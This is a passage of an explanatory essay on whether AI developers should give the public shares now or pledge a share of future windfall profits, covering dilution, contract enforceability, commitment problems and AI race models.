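# Issuing Equity to the Public Now Versus Promising a Share of Future AI Profits

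## What separates a promise of profits from a share in the company?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) may earn far larger profits than any company has so far, and for more than a decade researchers, legislators and some of the developers have proposed ways to share some of them with the public. Most of the proposals take one of two forms. A developer can make a profit pledge, which is a promise to pay out some of its future profits when they arrive. Or it can hand over equity, meaning ownership in the company, to a fund, a trust, a government or individual citizens before anyone knows how large the profits will be. One equity proposal is the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, a bill from US Senator Bernie Sanders. It would use a one-time tax payable in stock to move half the equity of OpenAI, Anthropic and other large developers into a fund that pays every American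 a dividend, according to RadicalxChange's *Two Radical Ways to Share AI Ownership* (2026), an essay from a group that campaigns for new kinds of common ownership.

Ten percent of a company's profits is legally very different from ten percent of its shares, though the two may bring in similar amounts of money in a good year.

### A company of 100 shares

A share is one unit of ownership in a company. If a small company has 100 shares, and the founder has 60, an investor has 30 and the town library has 10, then the library owns a tenth of the company.

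This year the company makes a profit of $1,000. The money belongs to the company, and the shareholders have no automatic claim to it. The directors, whom the shareholders elect, decide how much to keep for the business and how much to pay shareholders as a dividend. If they pay out $500, each share brings $5 and the library gets $50. If they pay out nothing, neither the library nor the founder gets any money, but the $1,000 stays in the company, and the library still owns a tenth of the company. If a buyer later takes over the company for $20,000, the library gets $2,000.

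Shares usually also let their holders vote on directors and on large decisions such as a merger. The company's charter, its founding document, sets these rights and can create several classes of shares. One class might carry one vote per share, another ten votes, and another dividends but no vote. If the founder's 60 shares carried ten votes each and the other 40 shares carried one each, the founder would cast 600 of the 640 votes, about 94 percent, while owning 60 percent of the company.

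A company can also create new shares. Suppose it issues 25 to a public fund, bringing the total to 125. The fund now owns 20 percent, and the library's 10 shares have dropped from 10 percent of the company to 8. This fall in a holder's percentage is called dilution. The existing owners bear the whole cost and the company pays out no cash, so even a developer that is short of money can give away equity.

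Now suppose the library has no shares, and the company has instead promised it 10 percent of each year's profit. This year the library is due $100, more than the $50 dividend. But it has no vote, it gets nothing in a year without profit, and it gets nothing from the $20,000 sale unless the promise covers a sale.

### The windfall clause

The best-known profit pledge for AI applies only to enormous profits. Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, sketched it in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A company would distribute its profits as usual up to a very high ceiling, such as a trillion dollars a year, and anything above the ceiling would be shared evenly among all of humanity. Bostrom thought signing such a "windfall clause" should cost a company almost nothing, because any given firm is extremely unlikely to reach the ceiling and investors largely ignore such remote outcomes.

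O’Keefe, Cihon and colleagues (2020), in *The Windfall Clause*, worked the idea out at Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI. In their version a company voluntarily binds itself, in advance, to donate part of any windfall. They count profits before income tax, and as the indicative mark of a windfall they take annual profits of at least 1 percent of gross world product, the yearly output of the whole world economy. They offer this schedule as an illustration:

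| Annual profits as a share of gross world product | Rate on the profits within the band |
|---|---|
| 0% to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| 10% to 100% | 50% |

The bands work like income-tax brackets. Each rate applies only to the profits inside its band, so a company never loses by earning more. O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in 2060, when they project world output of $268 trillion (both in 2010 dollars). The company would owe nothing on the first $268 billion, 1 percent on the next $2.412 trillion and 20 percent on the remaining $2.32 trillion. In total it would owe about $488 billion, a little under a tenth of its profits.

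The same obligation looks small when discounted to 2019. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1 percent chance that the company reaches that profit by 2060 and then owes $488 billion every year forever. Using a 10 percent discount rate, they put the present cost of the promise at about $649 million, roughly 60 percent more than Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate cash donor of 2015, gave away that year.

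The low figure also matters legally. A large plurality of major American corporations are incorporated in Delaware, where directors must act in the company's interest but courts let them make charitable gifts of a "reasonable" size. As a guide, the courts look to the tax rules, which cap a company's deduction for gifts at 10 percent of its taxable income. A windfall payment could exceed that. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that a court should judge the clause by its expected cost at signing, as it would judge stock options. Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg options in 2005, the year investors valued the company at $100 million. They were worth over $5.3 billion before tax when he exercised them in 2012 and 2013, but that would not make the 2005 grant unreasonable. The analogy seems sound, though O'Keefe and colleagues concede that courts might be more willing than usual to depart from precedent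 for such a novel contract.

O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the clause can be worth much to the public even though it costs a company so little, because people may feel more secure just from knowing that it exists, and because society should not discount a distant concentration of wealth and power at the rate an investor would use. These are reasonable answers, but each works only if people can count on the company to pay. A company can also be very successful and still owe nothing under the schedule. Apple, the most profitable technology company of 2018, earned about 0.06 percent of world output that year and would have owed nothing. A developer that spends all its revenue on growth reports no profit and would also owe nothing, however valuable its shares had become. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest market value as an alternative base, because managers cannot easily push it down without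 upsetting shareholders, but they note that a company might then owe money in a year when it had made no profit.

### A promised gift and a completed one

American courts, like English courts before them, are reluctant to enforce a promise to make a gift. If an uncle promises his niece $10,000 and then changes his mind, she generally cannot make him pay. A promise is normally binding only as part of a bargain, in which each side gives something in return for what it gets. Lawyers call what each side gives "consideration".

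The main exception is for reliance. Under the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, a promise is binding if the promisor should have expected someone to act on it, someone did, and only enforcement can avoid injustice. In one of its illustrations, a mother's promise to give her son land becomes binding after he gives up his homestead elsewhere, moves in and improves the property for a year. The Restatement also allows a promise to a charity to bind without proof that anyone relied on it, but California and New York require some actual step in response to the promise.

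O'Keefe and colleagues use these rules to argue that a windfall clause would hold up in court. The organisation that will distribute the money could take on duties in return, such as publicising the company's generosity, which would make the clause an ordinary bargain. Failing that, just setting up the organisation should count as reliance, even in California and New York. The 1 percent band also helps, because a company that has made small payments for years will find it hard to argue later that it never meant to be bound.

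All this is plausible for a carefully drafted contract with a named counterparty. It is much less plausible for a promise in a blog post or a speech, where it may be unclear who could sue. The Restatement rule that makes a promise binding when someone has relied on it also lets a court limit the remedy "as justice requires", so the recipient may win the case and collect less than the full amount.

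Even if the promise has no legal loopholes, the public, or whoever acts for it, is a creditor. If the company does not pay, the creditor has to sue, prove how much is due, win in court and on any appeal, and then collect. The more the company owes, the more reason it has to resist, and it keeps the money until the process is over.

Once a gift is complete, anyone who wants to undo it has to act. A gift is complete when the giver intends to give the property and delivers it, and the recipient accepts it. The giver cannot then take it back out of regret. With shares, the step that corresponds to delivery is normally an entry in the company's register of shareholders. After that entry, the library in the example owns its 10 shares without needing anyone to keep a promise. Someone who wants to undo the gift has to change the charter, issue many new shares, or persuade a legislature to take the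 library's shares. Some of these moves are easier than they should be, but if a court does nothing, the library still owns its shares.

This difference is limited, because a share is also a bundle of legal claims against a company, recorded in a ledger that the company keeps, and its owner may end up in court too. The creditor is better placed than the shareholder in one respect. A company can pay dividends only out of what remains after its liabilities, and O'Keefe and colleagues count a windfall payment that is due as one of those liabilities. A solvent company that obeys the law therefore makes that payment before its shareholders get anything.

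### From promise to property

Several legal instruments fall between a bare promise of profits and a completed transfer of shares. They differ in what the public holds at signing.

| Instrument | What exists on the day of signing | What still has to happen |
|---|---|---|
| Pledge | A statement of intention, which a court may well not enforce | The company has to choose to pay |
| Binding contract | A right to sue for payment if the agreed conditions occur; no shares | The conditions have to occur, and the company has to pay or lose in court |
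| Contingent security | A registered or tradable claim that belongs to the public's representative; the shares it may turn into do not exist yet | A stated event has to occur, and the company has to pay or issue the shares |
| Warrant | A contractual right to obtain shares later, at a set price or when a condition is met; again no shares yet | The holder has to use the right and pay any price due, and the company has to issue the shares |
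| Escrowed shares | Real shares, in the hands of a third party | The third party has to release them once the agreed conditions are met |
| Shares held outright | Full ownership, with the dividends and votes of that class | Nothing |

The biggest difference is between the warrant and the escrowed shares. A warrant is property in that its holder owns it and may be able to sell it, but it is still a claim that the company do something in future. If the company refuses to issue the shares, the holder has to sue, as a creditor would. Escrowed shares already exist, so the company no longer has to create them.

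The order is rough because the terms can matter more than the name. A warrant that the holder can exercise tomorrow at a cent a share is almost a share. Escrowed shares may be worth less than a good warrant if they return to the company on a condition it controls. The order also doesn't measure value. A pledge of half a company's profits is worth more than owning a thousandth of the company, if the company keeps its word.

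It also makes little difference whether a company promises cash or shares. A company that owes $1 billion in cash can raise the money by selling $1 billion of new shares. A company that owes $1 billion in new shares can issue them and then spend $1 billion buying back others, leaving the number of shares about the same. Either way, the public has to wait for the company to keep its promise. An instrument is closer to property when more of the transfer is already finished.

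### Where the idea of early equity came from

The 2020 report includes an equity option, but it is still a promise, because no shares would exist until the windfall came. As a possible variation on their schedule, O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a company could owe shares instead of dollars, and create them for a nonprofit when its profits or market value pass a set level. The nonprofit might hold contingent convertible bonds, which are loans that turn into shares if a stated event occurs, here the arrival of windfall profits. The public's shares would carry no votes. Investors might avoid a company that has signed away part of a future windfall and choose a rival that has not. O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that paying in equity would ease this concern, because the company could still sell new investors preferred shares with a prior claim on the windfall. O'Keefe later passed on the view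 that it was probably better to issue very junior equity at signing and hold it in trust.

The report comes closer to considering ownership from the start when it compares the clause with a "Sovereign Automation Fund", a proposed public body that would acquire shares in AI companies and pass votes and dividends on to citizens. The authors grant that companies would get used to such a fund early, whereas a company nearing windfall profits might fight the clause. But they argue that companies will be slower to accept the fund, because they are more likely to have to meet an obligation that starts now than one that starts only when profits reach 1 percent of world output.

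A year later, in the summer of 2021, Anthropic's leadership circulated a memo on a related idea, titled "An Economic Model for Compensating Data Producers". The company was only months old. The memo became public as an exhibit in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, a class action in a federal court in California. According to RadicalxChange, it proposed treating a trained model as a kind of corporate entity, in which the people whose work had trained it would hold equity in proportion to their contributions. The memo called this "a sort of 'guaranteed basic capital' for the machine age". Companies would grant the equity voluntarily at first, and the practice would become a norm and eventually a legal right.

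This plan would have given writers, artists and other data producers a stake in a model, which is different from giving the general public shares in Anthropic. Its authorship is also uncertain. RadicalxChange's notice *Anthropic's Unsealed Memo Validates Data Dignity* (March 2026) credits the framework to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In a later essay, the group says that nobody knows who wrote the memo, but that notes in the margins show Amodei and two colleagues, Chris Olah and Andy Jones, taking it seriously. The March notice quotes Amodei's worry about "collective action problems or blunt government action". RadicalxChange explains the collective action problem as one in which a company that gives value away competes against companies that do not, which is the same problem O'Keefe and colleagues had met with investors.

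Anthropic has since proposed a plan that uses its own shares. Its announcement of 18 October 2026, *Investing in the public benefit*, commits 5 percent of them to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, if stockholders approve. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a set baseline. The fund might make large donations to nonprofits or give money directly to particular groups of people.

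Anthropic's share fund plan is probably closer to a promise than to property, despite the word "shares". The fund is to be a wholly owned limited liability company, which Anthropic chose over a charity so that it could move between kinds of giving. A company controls the shares its own subsidiary holds, and there is no outside owner to object if the plans change. The further 2 percent steps are at the board's discretion, so it is hard to see how anyone could sue for them. Other terms could bind the company more firmly, but as of 21 October, stockholders had not yet approved the plan and Anthropic had not disclosed who would oversee the fund or receive its support, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Leaves Governance Open in 5% Share Fund Plan Ahead of IPO* (2026).

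## When is a small share now worth more than a large promise?

Five percent of a developer's shares now can be worth more to the public than a pledge of 20 percent of its future profits. The public owns the shares immediately, but it receives the profits only if the company keeps its promise, perhaps decades later and under different managers. The value of the promise therefore depends on the chance of payment, and critics of the windfall clause suspect that this chance is lowest when the payment would be largest.

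### Why a rich developer might not pay

Economists call it a commitment problem when someone has reason to make a promise now, will have reason to break it later, and cannot bind themselves to keep it. A windfall clause is prone to this problem because a company owes little under it until it is enormously rich. In the 2020 schedule, the rate jumps from 1 to 20 percent only once annual profits pass 1 percent of world output. O'Keefe and colleagues found no company in history that had earned that much, and they accept that such a company would be among the most powerful actors in the world.

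Such a company would have a strong incentive to escape its promise. Suppose its profits reach 10 percent of world output in 2060. If world output is then $268 trillion, as in the earlier example, the company earns $26.8 trillion that year and owes about $4.8 trillion of it. Reducing its chance of losing a lawsuit over that payment by one percentage point would be worth about $48 billion. The company could rationally spend trillions on lawyers if it needed to do so to win.

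The people who draft a windfall clause today might have $10 million to spend. A company willing to spend $1 trillion to escape it would outspend them by 100,000 to one. Nobody has fought a legal dispute on that scale. The American tobacco settlement of 1998 came to $206 billion over 25 years, and the states' legal fees came to more than $8 billion.

Spending more on a lawsuit doesn't improve the odds of winning in proportion. A judge can read only so many briefs, and a clear contract with an undisputed profit figure leaves little to argue about. In the "McLibel" case, McDonald's spent millions of pounds suing two campaigners over a leaflet. They defended themselves on about £30,000 and lost, but the judge upheld some of their claims, and the European Court of Human Rights later ruled that the lack of legal aid had made the trial unfair. But a company with trillions at stake could do more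 than hire lawyers. O'Keefe and colleagues themselves list bribing, threatening or manipulating lawmakers, judges and witnesses among the ways a signatory might defeat the clause.

The public normally has ways to punish a company that breaks its word. Customers can leave, staff can quit, and voters can elect people who will tax it. These threats may weaken as AI takes over more of the economy. This is the main objection to windfall clauses in *Predistribution over Redistribution*, by Saffron Huang and Sam Manning. Huang co-founded the Collective Intelligence Project, which works on democratic control of technology and published the paper, and Manning is at the Centre for the Governance of AI. They argue that a windfall clause would start to work only after wealth and political power had concentrated in a few hands. The owners could then overturn the clause, get around it or ignore it.

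In a later essay, *Here's How To Share AI's Future Wealth*, Huang and Manning explain why citizens might be too weak to object. Governments listen to citizens partly because they need the taxes citizens pay on income from work. If AI systems produce most of the wealth, citizens go from funding the state to receiving payments from it. Huang and Manning therefore want to spread ownership and skills before the wealth arrives, which they call "predistribution". One of their examples is a public fund to which AI companies contribute shares according to how much publicly funded research they have used.

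Some of the historical examples used to support this argument are evidence against it. The US government broke up the Bell System, the American telephone monopoly, whose revenue peaked at about 0.4 percent of world output in the 1970s. The British Crown took over the East India Company, which had its own armies. The Collective Intelligence Project essay predicts that governments would probably split up, regulate or even nationalise an AI company before it reached windfall profits. The public would then be less helpless than the argument implies, but would never collect under the clause. Shares might do better in that case, because shareholders normally keep shares in the pieces when a government splits up a company.

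The public also does not always need shares to collect part of a company's profits. Huang and Manning point out that Norway taxes oil profits at 78 percent and puts the money into a sovereign wealth fund. This works because the companies still need Norway's permission to drill. A profit pledge from an AI developer could work equally well for as long as the developer needs something the public controls.

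### What a court could order

If the company breaks its promise and the public's representative sues, a court may have no useful remedy to offer. *England & Wales & Windfalls*, a law student's survey of how the clause would fare under English law, written for a project shelved in 2023, calls this the clause's most serious weakness and finds no easy fix. English and Delaware contract law are similar enough for the problem to matter in America too.

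The usual remedy for a broken contract is damages, a sum meant to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had performed. That sum is easy to work out if the company has already earned its windfall and refuses to pay. It is much harder to work out if the company acts earlier. Suppose it sells a promising system to a company that never signed the clause, and two years later the system transforms the economy. At the time of the sale, the public has lost only a chance of money that nobody has earned yet. English judges put a value on lost chances, but they award nothing for a chance they regard as remote speculation. A judge could take that view of the claim that one company will soon earn over 1 percent of world output, even a year before it comes true.

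A court can also order a company to do what it promised, a remedy called specific performance. English courts usually refuse this order when damages would be adequate, as they typically are for a promise of money. They also refuse it to someone who gave nothing in return for the promise, and they generally won't force a company to break a contract with an innocent buyer. They are somewhat more likely to enforce a promise of shares this way, because courts often treat shares in a private company as something money cannot replace.

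A company could try to avoid a clause promising a share of its future profits by selling its AI system. O'Keefe and colleagues have a good answer to this. The sale price counts as profit, so the clause applies to it, and directors have no reason to accept less than the system is worth. But the company would receive no price if it put the system into a new company and gave the new shares directly to its existing shareholders. A public fund with 5 percent of the old company would then get 5 percent of the new one, while a fund relying on the clause would get nothing unless the drafters had foreseen the move or a court found bad faith.

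American law reads a duty of good faith into contracts, and O'Keefe and colleagues also expect the law against moving assets away from creditors to cover the crudest evasions. English judges are more reluctant to impose a duty of good faith. According to *England & Wales & Windfalls*, the Court of Appeal had ruled on an express good-faith clause only once in a decade, and it limited that clause to two parts of the contract. The survey concludes that the missing remedies could make the whole agreement "practically unenforceable". That seems too strong for a payment already due on published profits, but it may well be right about a developer that starts moving its assets early.

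### Votes instead of promises

Rulers in nineteenth-century Europe faced a similar difficulty. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and the new voters stood to gain from taxing the rich. Taxes rose from about 8 percent of national product in 1867 to almost 19 percent in 1927. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that the elite gave up its monopoly on power because it feared revolution and because nobody would have believed a promise to share its wealth.

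In their model, a rich elite governs, and the poor majority can threaten a revolution only in some periods. In such a period, the elite can pay the poor not to revolt. But once the danger passes, the elite has no reason to keep paying, and the poor know this in advance. If dangerous periods are rare, even the largest payment the elite can make today is worth less to the poor than a revolution. The elite then extends the vote, because a poor majority with votes can set taxes in the quiet periods too.

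The model gives the opposite result when the threat is frequent. If the poor could revolt in nine years out of ten, they could expect to be paid in about as many, and the elite could keep power by paying. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the most developed socialist party of the time, responded by creating a welfare state.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2018) posted a correction to the paper, but the commitment argument has lasted. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Scientific Background to the Sveriges Riksbank Prize in Economic Sciences* (2024) restates it as part of the reason for giving them and Simon Johnson that year's economics prize. In Acemoglu's general account, people who hold political power cannot bind their future selves because no outside body can force them to keep a deal.

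An AI company does have such a body above it, namely the state. The commitment problem in this strong form returns only to the extent that the company outgrows the state. A company that keeps needing permits, electricity, chips and customers resembles the elite under frequent threat, and its promises are more believable for that reason. Union Minière du Haut-Katanga, which mined uranium in the Belgian Congo during the development of the atomic bomb, is a small example that O’Keefe and colleagues describe. It earned so much that it feared nationalisation, and in 1946 it offered the colonial government a cheque for social welfare, worth somewhere between $22 million and $109 million in 2015 money. (The governor declined, for fear of drawing attention to the size of the profits.)

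The historical parallel also gives only limited support to small shareholdings. The vote gave the poor power over all future taxes. A 5 percent stake in a company gives its owner money but very little power, and none if the shares carry no votes. Acemoglu and Robinson's argument supports transferring something the company cannot easily take back, but it does not show that a few percent of the shares would be enough.

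Timing matters for any such transfer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) similarly concludes that in bargains between people and AI systems, a commitment device is most likely to work if people make it while they still have leverage. But the developer faces a commitment problem too. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that reformers cannot credibly promise to compensate an elite once it has given up power. Likewise, a government that accepts 5 percent of a company this year cannot promise that its successor won't demand another 10 percent. A developer that expects to be taxed heavily whatever it gives may reasonably keep its shares.

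Elites can have reasons other than fear of revolt to give people secure property. *Why do elites extend property rights* (2024) models a self-interested elite that does so voluntarily, because people invest more when they can keep what they build. A developer that wants a country to build power stations for it, or workers to share what they know, might give them a stake for a similar reason.

### Reasons to expect payment

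The promise is weakest when made to humanity in general, because billions of people with a tiny claim each would struggle to organise a lawsuit. O'Keefe and colleagues instead propose a contract with one organisation or a few, which would receive the whole payment and so have good reason to enforce it. The company could agree to pay each recipient's legal fees and let it use any AI that would otherwise give the company an advantage in court. The contract could also include the usual protections from loan contracts, such as rules on accounting and on where the company may be based.

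This would make the legal contest less lopsided, but the fees and the AI access are further promises from the same company. The developer could solve that by endowing the organisation with a legal fund at signing, though this would mean handing over some property early, worth much less than 5 percent of its shares.

The law also protects an old windfall clause against shareholders who sue to stop the payments as a breach of the directors' duties. In Delaware, shareholders normally have about three years from signing to sue, and O'Keefe and colleagues read the cases to mean that later payments do not restart that period. Courts are also reluctant to cancel the contractual rights of an innocent party. In the litigation over El Paso's merger with Kinder Morgan, the Delaware court thought that El Paso's shareholders would probably win their case, but it still refused to rewrite a deal in which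 the buyer had rights. These rules help managers keep the promise if they want to, but do little to stop them from breaking it.

Concern for their company's reputation gives managers some reason to keep a promise to share profits. Google announced before its 2004 stock-market listing that it would devote about 1 percent of its equity and profits to philanthropy, and O'Keefe and colleagues report that it followed through in 2005. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the sum was small and the wait was only a year. The consequences of refusing to pay matter more. O'Keefe and colleagues think that a company with windfall profits and no commitment to share them might face much higher taxes or expropriation, so paying could be cheaper. This again depends on governments still being strong enough to tax the company.

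Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) reply differently in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*. They argue that companies themselves gain from a windfall clause because it makes the race to build powerful AI less dangerous. They start from an earlier model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, in which each company has a given level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a company down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is also the chance of avoiding a disaster that would destroy the prize for everyone.

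The last ingredient is "enmity", which measures how much a company minds losing. At 0, a rival's victory is as good as its own. At 1, it is as bad as the disaster. If all the companies know each other's capabilities, the leader's choice follows a simple rule, with 1 as the maximum:

safety = lead over the second company ÷ enmity

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, which leaves a 60 percent chance of disaster. If every company has pledged 60 percent of the prize to good causes, and the companies value money given to those causes three quarters as much as money they keep, losing is less bad for a company because it also values what the winner gives away. Effective enmity falls to about 0.24, and the leader's safety level rises to 0.85. The leader's expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.72, even though it has pledged most of its winnings.

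Bova and colleagues find that companies gain from joining under a wide range of assumptions, and that they gain most when the race is most dangerous. They call an early clause credible because they find that companies rarely want to leave once they learn who is ahead. But the commitment problem starts after the race, which their model doesn't cover. They assume that the winner pays, though they acknowledge that a real winner might be powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings and go back on its word.

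This assumption also matters for the race. If the companies in the example think there is only a 50 percent chance that the winner will pay, the 60 percent pledge counts as 30 percent, and the leader's safety drops from 0.85 to 0.53. Transferring shares before the race could reduce the winner's prize without anyone having to trust a promise, but the transfer would have to be very large. A public claim on 5 percent of the prize raises the leader's safety only from 0.40 to 0.42, which is less than the 60 percent pledge achieves even when companies doubt it will be paid.

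*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) has a similar result from another race model, in which the incentive to deploy an unsafe system first disappears if two rivals share the prize equally. That model treats a windfall clause as a guaranteed payment to the runner-up, but the 2020 clause would pay an organisation acting for the public.

Companies would also have to commit together. Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause should bind nobody until every competitor has signed. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that if the companies publicly urge each other to sign, the British competition authority might treat the whole arrangement as an illegal restraint on competition, which would make it void. The paper describes this as unlikely but worth guarding against.

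### What each would pay

The chance of payment can be set against the sums involved. Take a company whose profits equal 10 percent of world output. Under the 2020 schedule it owes nothing on the first 0.1 percent, 1 percent of the next 0.9 and 20 percent of the remaining 9. That adds up to 1.809 percent of world output, or about 18 percent of the company's profits. (The Collective Intelligence Project essay gives 1.81 percent as a share of the company's profits, and complains that billions of people would have to divide less than 2 percent of them. The figure is actually a share of world output, so the clause is ten times as generous as the essay makes it look.)

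Suppose the public instead owns 5 percent of the same company, the same size as the block Anthropic plans to put into its fund. If the company pays out all its profits as dividends, the public gets 0.5 percent of world output. The promise would be worth more on average only if the chance of payment were above 0.5 ÷ 1.809, or about 28 percent. The table gives the same calculation for other levels of profit, with all amounts as shares of world output.

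| Annual profits | Owed under the clause | Income from 5% of the shares | Chance of payment at which the two are equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.004% | 0.025% | None; the shares always bring more |
| 1% | 0.009% | 0.05% | None; the shares always bring more |
| 1.27% | 0.064% | 0.064% | 100% |
| 2% | 0.209% | 0.1% | 48% |
| 5% | 0.809% | 0.25% | 31% |
| 10% | 1.809% | 0.5% | 28% |
| 50% | 21.809% | 2.5% | 11% |

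When a company's profits are below about 1.27 percent of world output, the shares bring in more than the promise, even if the company is certain to keep it. Every company in history has had profits below this level. In 2020, only Saudi Aramco earned enough to owe anything under the schedule.

Above that level, the chance of payment needed to make the promise worth more than the shares falls as profits grow, because the promised rate rises with profits while the shareholding stays at 5 percent. But if the critics are right, the actual chance of payment also falls, so the choice depends on which falls faster. If a company earning 10 percent of world output had a 20 percent chance of paying, the promise would be worth 0.36 percent of world output on average, and the shares would be the better choice. With a 60 percent chance, the promise would be worth about 1.09 percent and would be better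 than the shares. Nobody can tell from experience which estimate is closer, and either seems defensible.

The company might also pay only part of what it owes. At the 10 percent level, if it negotiates its debt down to 28 cents on the dollar, the public gets about as much as it would have from the shares. Companies often settle disputes, so partial payment may be a more realistic assumption than full payment or none.

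These figures depend on generous assumptions about the shares. If new share issues have cut the public's holding to 2.5 percent by the time the profits arrive, the break-even chance at the 10 percent level drops from 28 to about 14 percent. The clause also counts profits before income tax, while shareholders get only what is left after it, so if tax takes a fifth of the profits, the break-even chance drops from 28 to about 22 percent. Finally, the calculation treats the shares as certain to pay, but a developer strong enough to escape a contract might be able to take property as well. The comparison then depends on how much more reliable the shares are than the promise.

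The table also assumes that the company pays out all its profits, which companies rarely do. If it keeps some, the shares should rise in value, and a fund that needs cash can sell a few.

### What each costs at the start

When a developer gives away 5 percent of its shares, its existing owners immediately lose 5 percent of what the company is worth. That loss equals the expected cost of the clause, $649 million on the 2020 assumptions, only if the company is worth about $13 billion. For a company worth $500 billion, the shares cost $25 billion, almost 40 times as much as the clause.

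This is an advantage of the promise, because a voluntary scheme gives the public nothing if companies refuse to join, and a board that would never part with $25 billion might accept a remote obligation worth $649 million. But an investor who shared those assumptions would pay no more than $649 million for the right to receive the payments. The public may have good reason to value them more highly, because the money would come when AI had put many people out of work. O'Keefe and colleagues compare the clause to insurance against becoming unemployable. The shares would pay less than the promise in that future and more in ordinary ones, when people need the money less.

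The promise is cheap only while the windfall looks distant and unlikely. If investors saw a 10 percent chance of a windfall in ten years, rather than a 1 percent chance in 2060, the expected cost of the promise would rise from $649 million to about $170 billion. A company would then have much less reason to sign, which is why O'Keefe and colleagues call their proposal time-sensitive. Shares also cost more to give away when investors expect larger profits, so a developer that waits will find both commitments harder to make.

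The public carries more risk with shares than with a windfall clause, under which it has nothing to lose until a payment falls due. A stake worth $25 billion today could be worth $5 billion after a crash in AI stocks, and nothing if the company fails. Shareholders are not liable for a company's debts, so shares received for free cannot leave the public poorer than before. But a fall in their value is a real loss if the government gave tax relief or a licence in exchange for them, or has already planned its spending around the dividends.

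A developer could also give the public shares and sign the clause, since the clause adds little to the cost. If the developer's profits reached 10 percent of world output and it kept its promise, the public would get about 1.8 percent of world output from the clause and 0.4 percent from the shares. If the developer broke its promise, the public would still get 0.5 percent from the shares.

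## How can a public shareholding be diluted, and what prevents it?

A public fund that receives 5 percent of an AI developer today will probably own less than 5 percent by the time any windfall arrives. Developers sell new shares to pay for chips and data centres, and they give staff shares as part of their pay. Whether this dilution also makes the fund poorer depends on what the company gets in return for the new shares.

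### Percentage and value

Suppose a developer has 100 million shares, of which the fund owns 5 million, and investors want to buy 20 percent of the company as it will stand after the sale. The company has to issue 25 million new shares, because 25 million is 20 percent of 125 million. The fund's stake falls from 5 percent to 4 percent. Two more such rounds would reduce it to 2.56 percent.

| Funding round | New shares | Total shares | The fund's percentage |
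|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first | None | 100 million | 5% |
| First | 25 million | 125 million | 4% |
| Second | 31.25 million | 156.25 million | 3.2% |
| Third | 39.06 million | 195.31 million | 2.56% |

Each round multiplies the fund's percentage by 0.8. The eighth round would take it below 1 percent.

But the investors' money goes into the company and raises its value. If the company was worth $10 billion before the first round, each share was worth $100 and the fund's stake was worth $500 million. When the investors pay $100 a share for 25 million new shares, they add $2.5 billion and the company is worth $12.5 billion. The fund now owns 4 percent, which is still worth $500 million. If the investors pay only $50 a share, the company raises $1.25 billion, each share is worth $90 afterwards, and the fund loses $50 million. If the company gives the new shares away, each share falls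 to $80 and the fund loses $100 million, a fifth of its stake's value.

Insiders can profit from this. Founders who owned 60 million of the old shares and gave themselves all 25 million new ones would lose $1.2 billion on the old shares and gain $2 billion on the new. Such a blatant gift invites a lawsuit, because the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law* does not let a charter shield directors from damages for disloyalty to the company or its shareholders. Smaller transfers are harder to challenge. When staff receive shares, for instance, the company gets work instead of money. The fund loses nothing if the work is worth as much as the shares, but outsiders can rarely tell whether it is.

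Even a fair market price may not protect the public's interest in a windfall. Bostrom thought that investors largely ignore outcomes this remote. If the buyers of new shares pay nothing for the chance of a windfall, the fund loses part of its claim on the future it was meant to insure against. But the new money may make the windfall possible, since a developer that cannot raise capital may never produce one.

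### A start-up that dilutes its promise away

O'Keefe and colleagues hoped that paying the public in shares would reassure investors. In an online discussion in 2020, a commenter called Larks, who had worked as an equity analyst for five years, found this suggestion confusing. Larks asked how it would reassure them and considered three things the suggestion might mean.

One was that the company would simply pay in shares instead of cash, which Larks thought would change little.

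Another was that new investors would get shares that rank ahead of the public's claim. But rank matters in a bankruptcy, when the company would owe nothing under a windfall clause anyway. New investors worry about futures in which the company does very well, because the clause then takes money that would otherwise go to shareholders. Larks's general point was that an investment is worth its expected future payments. A clause that takes a fixed part of those payments lowers the company's value by about the same amount, however it is structured.

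The last possibility was that the clause would cover only the shares that existed when the company signed. In Larks's example, a company with 80 shares signs a clause with a top rate of 50 percent, then sells 10 more shares. The most it could owe would be 50 percent × 80 ÷ 90, or 44.4 percent of its profits. This would reassure new investors, though they might still distrust managers who had already treated an earlier group badly.

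Covering only the original shares would also make the clause easy to escape. Larks imagined three founders who sign the clause when they start their company. Over the next few years they sell most of the company to venture capitalists, pay themselves and their staff in new shares, and list the company on the stock market. The clause covers none of the new shares, and Larks supposed that the original ones would make up about 1 percent of the company by the end. The company could then sell more new shares and use the money to buy back the original ones, leaving the clause with nothing to apply to.

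The 1 percent figure seems too low for ordinary fundraising. Five funding rounds at 20 percent each, a stock-market listing that sells another 15 percent, and staff awards of 3 percent a year for ten years would leave the original shares with about 21 percent of the company. The buyback would still work at 21 percent, but it would be a larger transaction.

Larks conceded that technology investors are oddly relaxed about dilution. Many companies leave share-based pay out of their adjusted earnings, and analysts often accept this because the company has spent no cash. A company might therefore be able to commit shares to the public without putting investors off, at least for a while.

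### Shares at the back of the queue

O'Keefe passed on a different idea, which came from feedback after the report was finished. The company would issue low-value "super-junior equity" when it signed, and a trust would hold it. O'Keefe gave no further terms.

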